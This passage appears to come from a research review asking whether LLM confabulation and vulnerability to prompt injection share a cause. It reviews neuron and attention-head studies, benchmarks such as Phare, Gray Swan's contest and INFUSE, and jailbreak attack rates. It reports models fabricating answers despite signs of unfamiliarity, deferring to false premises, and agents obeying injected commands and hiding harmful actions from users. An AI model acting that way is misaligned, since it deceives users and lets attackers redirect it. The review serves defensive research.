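The familiarity account has more trouble explaining the other three model families in the study. The largest models tested from the Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM families did not decline once in 1,600 answers each, a quarter of them about invented names. Yet probes on their activations separated real names from invented ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that success may come from the spelling of the names, since a classifier that saw only their letters reached 0.79. Even so, these models had no tendency to decline, and they fabricated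 although their activations showed that the name was probably unfamiliar. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar division between models that often refused and models that always produced a confident biography.

Refusal is also an imperfect measure of knowledge in Gemma. The model refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities. This looks more like a general tendency to refuse biographical questions than a lack of knowledge.

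Recognising a name also differs from knowing facts about the person. In Brzezinka's earlier paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in Bielik models of every size, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for only 19. A looser standard that forgave omissions raised these figures to 6 and 33. A model can therefore recognise a name without having reliable facts about it, which is the condition under which Haiku invented Karpathy's paper. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that came closer to measuring whether an answer was right, but it separated correct answers from errors with a score of only 0.73.

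### Fabrication with and without knowledge

Models sometimes give wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated these errors from those caused by a lack of knowledge. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters quiz questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected six answers to each question from each model. If all six were wrong, they counted the model as lacking the knowledge. If all six were right, they asked again with a different prompt and looked for errors.

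After one of the prompts that only told the model to be accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Other prompts adopted a persona, imitated ordinary requests, or described a weak student called Bob who needed only half marks to pass. Across all these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and to 7% to 14% of those in Natural Questions.

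Simhi and colleagues tested the distinction between errors a model makes despite knowing the answer and errors it makes because it doesn't know. They steered the models' activations towards those of correct answers, which should help only if the model has the knowledge. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. The gap supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

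The published figures make it possible to work out how common each kind is. The table uses the prompts that imitate ordinary requests:

| Model and questions | Errors for lack of knowledge | Errors despite knowledge | Share despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 7,356 | 825 | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 6,991 | 600 | 8% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 7,650 | 765 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 14,739 | 745 | 5% |
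| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 13,762 | 559 | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 14,689 | 651 | 4% |

The calculation assumes that the models would also get the unknown questions wrong with the new prompt. It leaves out questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. Counting all of those as errors despite knowledge, and using the prompts that caused the most errors, raises the share to about 20% on TriviaQA and 12% on Natural Questions. The setup also encouraged the models to answer everything, so an assistant that declines unfamiliar questions would make fewer errors from lack of knowledge.

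Stronger models can show the opposite balance on questions built to confuse them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 had to choose between the two names. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The researchers also tested the facts needed to decide separately, with one question for each scientist. In between 36% and 80% of the errors, the model had answered both of these questions correctly.

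Those percentages depend on how much the models knew. Gemini had the highest share, 80%, but it answered both questions correctly for 98% of the items, so almost any error it made would count as an error despite knowledge. Knowing the facts still made errors much less likely. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 6% of the time when it had both facts and 37% when it lacked at least one.

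Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from training that override the decisive fact. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. They suggest that the associations involve particular awards, institutions or fields, but they could not measure these associations in the training data. Their conclusions don't cover open-ended fabrication caused by a lack of knowledge. The results show that strong models still make errors despite having the relevant knowledge, but they don't establish how common such errors are in ordinary use.

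### How much could the hypothesis explain?

When a model is asked a question with no accompanying text and gets it wrong because it lacks the knowledge, the error doesn't support the undifferentiated-context hypothesis, because no passage supports the wrong answer. Excluding such errors on the quiz questions in *HACK* leaves roughly 4% to 12% of errors that could support the hypothesis, or up to 20% if the uncertain questions are included.

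Most of these candidates have little to do with sources either. Gemma's error rate on the TriviaQA questions it knew was 4.0% after instructions to be truthful and 4.2% after the story about Bob. If models made these errors because they took misleading text as evidence, the story should have caused many more errors than the instructions. Across the three models and both sets of questions, the extra errors after the story made up 0.4% to 2.6% of all errors. Even this small effect may come from the story's advice that guessing is better than leaving a blank.

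The errors in Hu and colleagues' study are evidence against the hypothesis. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. In a second set of 500 questions, the prompt contained the decisive fact, but the models still got 3.6% to 36.4% of the questions wrong. One of the paper's examples is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. They give too little weight to something in the context and too much to a habit from training.

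These studies mostly avoided false premises and misleading documents, so their results put no limit on context-induced fabrication. The share of users' encounters with fabrication that are context-induced is unknown, and the estimate for confabulation as a whole depends on it. If that share were a third, for example, the hypothesis could explain at most that third and about a tenth of the rest, or 40% in total. The true figure would be lower if some models accepted false premises because they change their answers too readily, no matter who is speaking.

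### Is mistaken familiarity a source error?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a source need not be an author. When Haiku credited Karpathy with someone else's paper, the familiarity of his name had an effect that only a memory of an actual paper should have had. On this view, the model made a source error about its own memory, so the hypothesis also covers closed-book fabrication.

The reply works best for models that normally decline. It predicts that their fabrications will cluster around names that are familiar to the model but about which it has stored few facts, as in the Karpathy case. Consistent with this, Gemma-4-12B's refusals for famous athletes were concentrated among those whose names produced a weaker familiarity signal. For obscure and invented athletes, though, the same signal hardly predicted which questions the model declined. The circuit account also predicts the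 clustering of fabrications, without using the idea of source, so the reply renames the mechanism without adding evidence.

This explanation fits poorly with the models that never declined, because their activations distinguished invented names from real ones and they wrote the biographies anyway. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain. The argument about grading supports the same conclusion, because on most tests a model with no memory of a birthday scores better by guessing a date than by abstaining, however accurately it can detect that it doesn't know.

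To include these cases, a defender of the hypothesis would have to say that a model makes a source error even when it recognises that it doesn't know the answer and gives one anyway. The hypothesis would then cover models that misjudge their memory, models that judge it correctly but ignore the result, and models that have no signal of what they remember, so no fabrication could count against it.

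Explaining both fabrication and prompt injection as source errors would require evidence that they share a mechanism. Familiarity depends on what the model's weights contain about a name, while the role a model assigns to a passage depends on tags, style and position. Other researchers have looked for a shared mechanism in neurons associated with hallucination, but the familiarity studies measured only refusals and answers. Those studies' method could test the link by steering Gemma-4-12B towards "familiar" and checking whether it obeys more commands planted in web pages, then steering the role it assigns to a passage and checking whether it invents more biographies. If each intervention affected only its own type of failure, fabrication and prompt injection would be separate defects.

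## Components that drive both fabrication and compliance

A model's familiarity with a name helps explain some invented answers, but it has no obvious link to obeying instructions on a web page. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a better candidate for a shared mechanism, a small set of neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers. Amplifying these neurons makes models give in more often to false premises, misleading passages, users' doubts and harmful requests. If the same neurons also made agents obey commands in tool output, confabulation and prompt injection would have a common cause, though perhaps not the one the undifferentiated-context hypothesis proposes.

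### Finding the neurons

A neuron here is a unit in one of a model's feed-forward networks. For each token, it computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to that number.

Gao and colleagues put trivia questions to each model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". For every neuron *j*, the researchers measured how much it contributed at each token:

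contribution of *j* = ‖output of *j* alone‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. A very active neuron can still have little effect on the layer's output, so raw activation would have been misleading.

They averaged the contributions over the answer words and, separately, over the other words. A logistic regression then had to recognise the answer words of wrong responses. Correct answers and filler words served as counterexamples, so that the regression would not select neurons that are active in any answer or any sentence. The fit minimised

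prediction error + λ × Σ |weight of *j*|

The second term penalises non-zero weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons", typically less than 0.1% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, the regression used about nine of roughly 459,000 neurons.

### How well they detect wrong answers

The researchers tested the classifiers on single responses to new questions. For comparison, they trained classifiers on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons, whose accuracy is in brackets:

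| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The last column uses questions such as who manufactures a nonexistent medicine. The selected neurons did very well on these questions in two of the models, but did worse than random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe detection as robust across all their settings, which overstates the result for this model.

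The regression's training data may explain this. The questions a model always gets right are familiar to it, and most of those it always gets wrong are not, so the regression could have selected neurons that respond to unfamiliar questions. When every entity is invented, every question is unfamiliar, so such neurons would not help to tell a made-up answer from a refusal. The high scores of the two larger models suggest that their neurons respond to more than unfamiliarity.

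### Turning the neurons up and down

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activity. They measured how often six models gave in on four tests:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about the colour of a cat's feathers
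- questions accompanied by a passage containing false information
- questions followed by the user's objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. In percentage points, that would be a rise of about 9 and 7 points over the whole range. Some curves dipped, and on the user's objections Gemma-3-4B's compliance rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that strong amplification pushes a model's activations outside their normal range.

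These effects are modest for a threefold amplification. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control for detection, but they do not describe scaling random neurons by the same factors. Some of the rise could therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from these neurons in particular, although a disturbance would have to push four different kinds of behaviour in the same direction.

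### Compliance or blindness to source?

Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as driving over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be false or unsafe. On their account, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what they seem to expect. They present this explanation as complementary to the argument that models fabricate because training rewards guessing.

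Over-compliance is an alternative to the undifferentiated-context hypothesis, since a model can be too compliant even when it correctly identifies who is speaking. In three of the four tests, the false premise, the objection or the harmful request does come from the user. In the fourth, the prompt asks the model to answer from a passage containing false information. A model that repeats the false information may therefore be doing what the user asked, even though this test looks more like one of source tracking.

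None of the four tests places a command in tool output, so the results do not show that these neurons affect prompt injection. An over-compliant agent might follow commands on a web page because it follows nearly any instruction. But it might instead comply so strongly with its user that it keeps to the user's task and ignores the page's commands.

The over-compliance reading also has a problem, because base models have no user to satisfy but seem to contain the same neurons. When Gao and colleagues applied their classifiers to the base versions of the models, the classifiers still detected wrong answers well above chance. Later training had also changed these neurons less than most others. The researchers conclude that the neurons emerge before the model is trained to be helpful. Base models may tend to continue as if an answer were available, and later training may turn that tendency into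 compliance, but the researchers did not test this by scaling the neurons in base models.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate the two readings by giving an agent the same harmless command in either the user's message or a web page, then scaling the neurons' activations. If scaling suppresses a general tendency to comply, the agent should obey both sources less often, but if it changes source tracking, only obedience to the web page should fall.

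The comparison has to use odds instead of percentages. Suppose an agent obeys the user 98% of the time and the web page 30% of the time, which are odds of 49:1 and 3:7. If suppressing the neurons divides both odds by five, the rates become 91% and 8%. Obedience to the page has fallen by 22 percentage points and obedience to the user by only 7, although the suppression affected both odds equally.

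One measure of fabrication could come from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which scales selected neurons, has the model write its references again and checks each field for errors. A second test could place the same false statement in the user's message and in the web page. Role probes would show whether scaling had changed the perceived source.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, built an intervention of the source-specific kind. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, so the model does not have to infer who wrote it. Each attention head then has a learned gate *g* for each kind of text:

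new attention weight ∝ old attention weight × σ(*g*)

σ maps *g* to a number between 0 and 1, so one head can give almost no attention to untrusted text while another still attends to it. The researchers trained only the gates, on examples in which the better response followed the user and the worse one followed an injected command.

On AgentDojo, the gates reduced the attack success rate for Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1% to 0.9%. With no attack present, the share of user tasks completed rose from 53.7% to 58.5%, so the model had not become less compliant in general. A source-specific mechanism should produce this pattern, but on another benchmark, AgentDyn, the share of completed tasks fell from 34% to 18%. In gpt-oss-20b, the gates also made the role probes more accurate on tool output and lowered the user scores of injected commands.

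Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the gated models were also less likely to treat false statements in tool output as true. That would be the natural next test of the common-cause hypothesis. The gates could do little to reduce closed-book fabrication, because they only redistribute attention between different kinds of text.

### Does switching the neurons off reduce fabrication?

Gao and colleagues showed that the neurons predict fabrication and influence compliance, but they did not report whether suppressing them makes a model invent fewer answers to ordinary questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the detection and examined this question more closely, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model.

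The classifiers for Gemma still performed better than chance (0.5), scoring 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. MedGemma's scores were somewhat lower. Each classifier used fewer than ten neurons.

The choice of neurons was much less stable. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the regression had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data and divided the number of neurons two selections shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.47 means they share about six. No neuron was selected for all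 three sets of questions.

The regression therefore picks a sample from a larger group of interchangeable neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same redundancy in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering medical questions. Neurons selected for their ability to detect errors did better than random ones only in very small sets, and by about 300 neurons, random sets did just as well.

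Cavus and colleagues then scaled the selected neurons and measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Neurons off | Neurons doubled | Random neurons instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 and 5 questions out of 500. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But the significance test compared the altered model with the unchanged one, not with the random control. In Gemma, switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, only one point less than switching off the selected ones.

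The direction of the change is a bigger problem. If these neurons cause a model to fabricate, switching them off should remove wrong answers, but there is no obvious reason why it would remove correct ones.

The over-compliance account could explain the fall, because the grading rules that Cavus and colleagues describe count refusals as incorrect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. With the neurons off, it declines ten questions that it had a one-in-five chance of guessing right. Its accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, but its wrong answers fall from 50 to 42. A small loss of accuracy could therefore hide a larger reduction in fabrication. Researchers would have to count refusals and wrong answers separately to find out whether it does.

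However, if this explanation were right, doubling the neurons' activity should make the model guess more often and get at least as many answers right. Accuracy fell in that condition too, by 0.6 and 1.9 points. Damage to the model's general abilities would explain why both raising and lowering the neurons' activity reduced accuracy, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule this out. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons affect answers, but gives no evidence that they cause fabrication.

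Gao and colleagues may also have selected neurons that are safer to suppress. They chose the strength of the penalty, λ, partly to preserve performance on trivia questions with the neurons switched off, while Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty. This difference could explain why suppression did harm in Cavus and colleagues' study, but it would not show that suppression reduces fabrication.

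Two other attempts to control errors through such neurons also failed. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled the neurons' activity in three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 questions from each of six fields. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant, and tripling their activity had no greater effect. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant advantage for selected neurons over random ones in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some combinations contained too few errors for a reliable test, but the larger ones gave the same result.

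Both groups point out that Gao and colleagues' causal evidence concerns over-compliance, not factual errors, but the two groups' own tests are poorly suited to detecting over-compliance. Most of the questions required the model to choose from fixed options, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw. This format gives little indication of whether the model has become more likely to answer that it doesn't know.

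The format also affects another of Vaddi and Vaddi's findings. Their classifiers scored 0.78 on average within a field but only 0.56 in a different field, so they conclude that each kind of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons. Some transfers scored far below chance, as low as 0.21. A classifier could score this low if it had learned which option a model tends to choose when it is wrong, and that link was reversed in the next task. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer between sets of open questions, including a score of 0.87 from trivia to biomedical questions. The neurons may therefore generalise across subjects but not across very different tasks.

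### Compliance and truthfulness can come apart

If over-compliance causes fabrication, changing how compliant a model is should also change how truthful it is. Experiments on attention heads have found that the two can change independently or even in opposite directions.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, separately identified the attention heads that respond most strongly when a user states a false belief and those that respond most strongly to false statements on their own. In twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were in both groups. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B increased how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging factual statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%.

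Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway. The large change in agreement shows that a model can become much more deferential without getting worse at judging facts. But if these heads carried the only signal that a statement is false, silencing them should have damaged factual judgements too, so the model must have another way to make those judgements. The experiment measured how well the model evaluates statements it is given, so it leaves open whether a more deferential model would invent more answers to questions that don't suggest one.

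In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from false answers, using two existing methods and one of their own. The model became more accurate on a test of common misconceptions but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single drive towards over-compliance would produce the opposite result, since weakening it should reduce both false answers and harmful compliance.

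Mahmoud and colleagues traced the conflict to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. Weakening these heads removes some errors but also some of the model's safety training. The two behaviours therefore share components, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a common cause makes both worse. Common misconceptions are also a special kind of error because a model can learn them directly from its training data.

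### Heads that copy a false claim from the prompt

The clearest causal result is on fabrication induced by context. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined three 7-billion-parameter models that take both images and text. The researchers kept only pictures whose objects a model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than there were, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three.

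The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they accepted the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and even described 59 cats in a picture of nine. They were also less sure of their own count when there were more objects, and two of the models accepted the false number more often when they were less sure. A model that weighed its evidence sensibly would show some of this pattern too, because a user's claim should count for more when the picture is hard to read, but it would not accept 59 cats.

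To find the components responsible, the researchers removed one attention head at a time, replacing its output at every token with its average over all tokens. They ranked the heads by how often removing them changed the false number to the true one, and then removed the top three or ten together:

| Model | Gives the false number, before and after | Gives the true number, before and after |
|---|---|---|
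| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Removing random heads from the same layers lowered the rate of false numbers by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The models could still count when asked a neutral question, and one of them got better at it. The same heads also mattered when the prompt named a false colour, for example by asking for a description of a purple banana. Removing them cut the share of descriptions that repeated the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

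These effects are far larger than those of scaling the hallucination-associated neurons, and here the intervention replaced false statements with true ones. Removing the heads stopped the models from copying a false claim, but the heads do not seem to drive compliance in general. When asked to repeat a sentence if a picture contained a certain object, the models still did so in 96% to 100% of cases with the heads removed.

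Two of the models use the same language model with different image components. They share their two most influential heads and half of their top ten, so the copying probably comes from the language model. Many of the heads are in the first layer, including the most influential one in each of the three models. The activations for the word "four" that enter this layer contain only the word and its position, because no earlier layer has added information from the surrounding text. A head in this layer therefore cannot rely on an earlier layer having identified who wrote the number.

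In that narrow sense, the first step of the copying does not depend on the source. Later layers can still discount what these heads pass on, and evidently do when the picture contains only a few objects. The false number in these experiments always came from the user, so the results do not show whether the models would copy it as readily from a web page. Researchers could test whether copying false claims and obeying injected commands depend on the same components by putting the false number in tool output beside an injected command, then removing the heads.

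## Whether the two failures rise and fall together across models

The experiments on neurons and attention heads did not measure fabrication and obedience to injected commands in the same model. Published test scores allow a cruder check without access to a model's activations. If poor source tracking causes both failures, models that fabricate more should also obey more injected commands.

### A benchmark that scores both

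Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, comes close to the study needed to test this prediction. It scores the same models on fabrication and on resistance to attack. Giskard reports using about 6,000 private samples for fabrication and 3,600 for resistance to attack. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) summarises the results for models from at least eight developers, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but gives no correlation between the two scores.

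The results Berenstein does give suggest that one score can change without the other. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was little or no better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at avoiding fabrication. Anthropic's models all resisted more than 75% of the jailbreaks, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet fabricated about as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

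Phare's attack score is a poor measure of prompt injection because it combines injection with jailbreaks. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so a model could identify the source of every passage and still comply. Some small models also resisted encoded attacks, probably because they could not decode them.

The fabrication score has a similar problem. A model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes in head-to-head comparisons, strongly predicted how factual its answers were but was almost unrelated to whether it challenged a false premise in the question. Berenstein suggests that users may prefer models that do not contradict them. But the same article also says that more capable models resisted misinformation better, so this finding is uncertain.

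### Capability as a hidden cause

A more capable model may know more facts and also cope better with attacks, for unrelated reasons. The two failures would then rise and fall together across models without any common defect. Partial correlation estimates how strongly they would be linked among models of equal capability. If *F* is the fabrication rate, *I* the injection rate and *C* a capability score, the formula is

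r(FI, holding C fixed) = [r(FI) − r(FC) × r(IC)] / √[(1 − r(FC)²) × (1 − r(IC)²)]

In a made-up example, the two failures correlate at 0.6 across 15 models, and each correlates at −0.7 with capability. Controlling for capability reduces the correlation between the failures to (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so capability accounts for most of the apparent link.

With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.36 to 0.67. The interval for the raw correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.85, so a researcher who computed only the raw correlation would report a significant link. It would take about 85 models to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.22 from zero, and more if many came from the same few families.

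The correction also depends on how well the capability score measures capability. If random error made up a fifth of the score's variance, the true correlation between capability and each failure would be about −0.78, and the partial correlation would be −0.03.

But controlling for capability can also hide much of the effect that the hypothesis predicts. If more capable models make fewer errors of both kinds because they track sources better, comparing only equally capable models would remove much of that effect, so a partial correlation near zero would not refute the hypothesis.

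Capability does not always protect against injection. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and models fine-tuned to resist attacks, and reports that models with better scores on the intended task also obeyed more injected commands. The same pattern appears in the GPT-5.6 family. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the flagship Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

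If capability lowers one failure and raises the other, it can hide a real link between them. For example, if capability correlates at −0.7 with fabrication and at +0.5 with injection, a raw correlation of zero between the two failures would become 0.57 after controlling for capability.

A model's release date is a poor measure of its capability. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested whether four models would drop their task and print an attacker's marker. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 97% of trials and the much newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%. GPT-4o mini, older than GPT-4.1 mini, did so in 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

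Model family can also create a correlation. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.89 between how much performance models lost under attack and how safe their responses were. This figure comes from only four models, two large ones from OpenAI and two small open-weight ones. Almost any measure on which the OpenAI models did better would produce a similar figure.

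One remedy is to compare each model with its family's average. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, similarly subtracts each model's average to calculate a correlation within models. It reports this alongside the correlation across models, both based on 21,532 runs.

### Fabrication scores depend on how refusals count

A model can avoid wrong answers by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, reports the two separately. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, including refusals and partial answers. This measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, so a model that declined every question would score zero.

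Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, Fable got 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable gave more right answers, but when it did not give the right answer, it was far more likely to give a wrong one than to decline to answer. Whether models that are more vulnerable to prompt injection also fabricate more could therefore depend on which of these figures a researcher chose.

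AA-Omniscience measures closed-book fabrication, the kind that the undifferentiated-context hypothesis explains least well. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested a case closer to the hypothesis, in which the context contained a false premise, although it came from the user. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, such as to use a package that does not exist. The models produced ungrounded code or claims in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. The 54% includes responses that warned about the problem and then wrote the code anyway.

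The hallucination rate fell more with model size on some of these requests than on others. On theoretical impossibilities, it fell from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those of at least 80 billion. On plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The models detected 86% of misspelled package names but accepted 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. A test made up mostly of impossible algorithms would therefore show a stronger link between fabrication and model size than one made up of fictional packages.

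The word "hallucination" can also refer to something other than invented facts about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the benchmark appears to count false claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later the same day. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. The revision increased Astra's advantage over Sol from about threefold to nearly fivefold, although the model's name stayed the same.

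### Injection scores depend on the attacker

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much an injection score depends on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so an agent that obeyed the command and mentioned it afterwards would have passed.

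In another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some cases are much easier to attack than others, and that further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail.

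The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the setting. Adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and external safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. VentureBeat reported that the rates varied by an order of magnitude across the four settings Anthropic tested. A comparison should therefore test every model in the same setting, with external safeguards on for all of them or off for all of them.

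The measured size of an improvement can also depend on the test. In the internal tests of indirect injection reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attack success rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI trains its models against the same family of automated attackers that it uses in the internal tests, which may explain part of the difference. The two ratios are also not strictly comparable because the number of attempts differs.

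Sources sometimes disagree even on whether a model's resistance to prompt injection has improved or worsened. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which examines the same system card, describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections. Both statements could be true if they refer to different tests in the card.

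Attacks that rarely succeed can still affect a model's work. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 8.4% of the time, but the share of its tasks that an automated judge counted as useful fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. The planted text evidently disrupted the model's work even when the model did not follow the attacker's command.

### How repeatable are the scores?

A model may be more or less vulnerable than others partly by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models of 1 billion parameters. They started with three base models for each of 25 training datasets. The three differed in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, for a total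 of 150 models.

Researchers collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts got past each model's safety training. For two models built from the same base model, the correlation between success rates across the prompts was 0.984, after correction for sampling noise. It was 0.811 for models from different training runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. The best of 91 attack templates against one model was also the best against a model from another run on the same data only 27% of the time.

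The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance between models in how often they gave in overall, though this figure is imprecise (95% interval 12% to 70%). The base model within each set of data accounted for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for 19%.

These results matter if a researcher uses one model to represent a developer's methods. If only 49% of the variance in injection scores came from those methods, a true correlation of 0.6 with a perfectly measured fabrication score would appear as about 0.42. Commercial models differ in much more than their data, so chance probably explains a smaller share of the differences between them. Also, the study tested jailbreaks, not injections.

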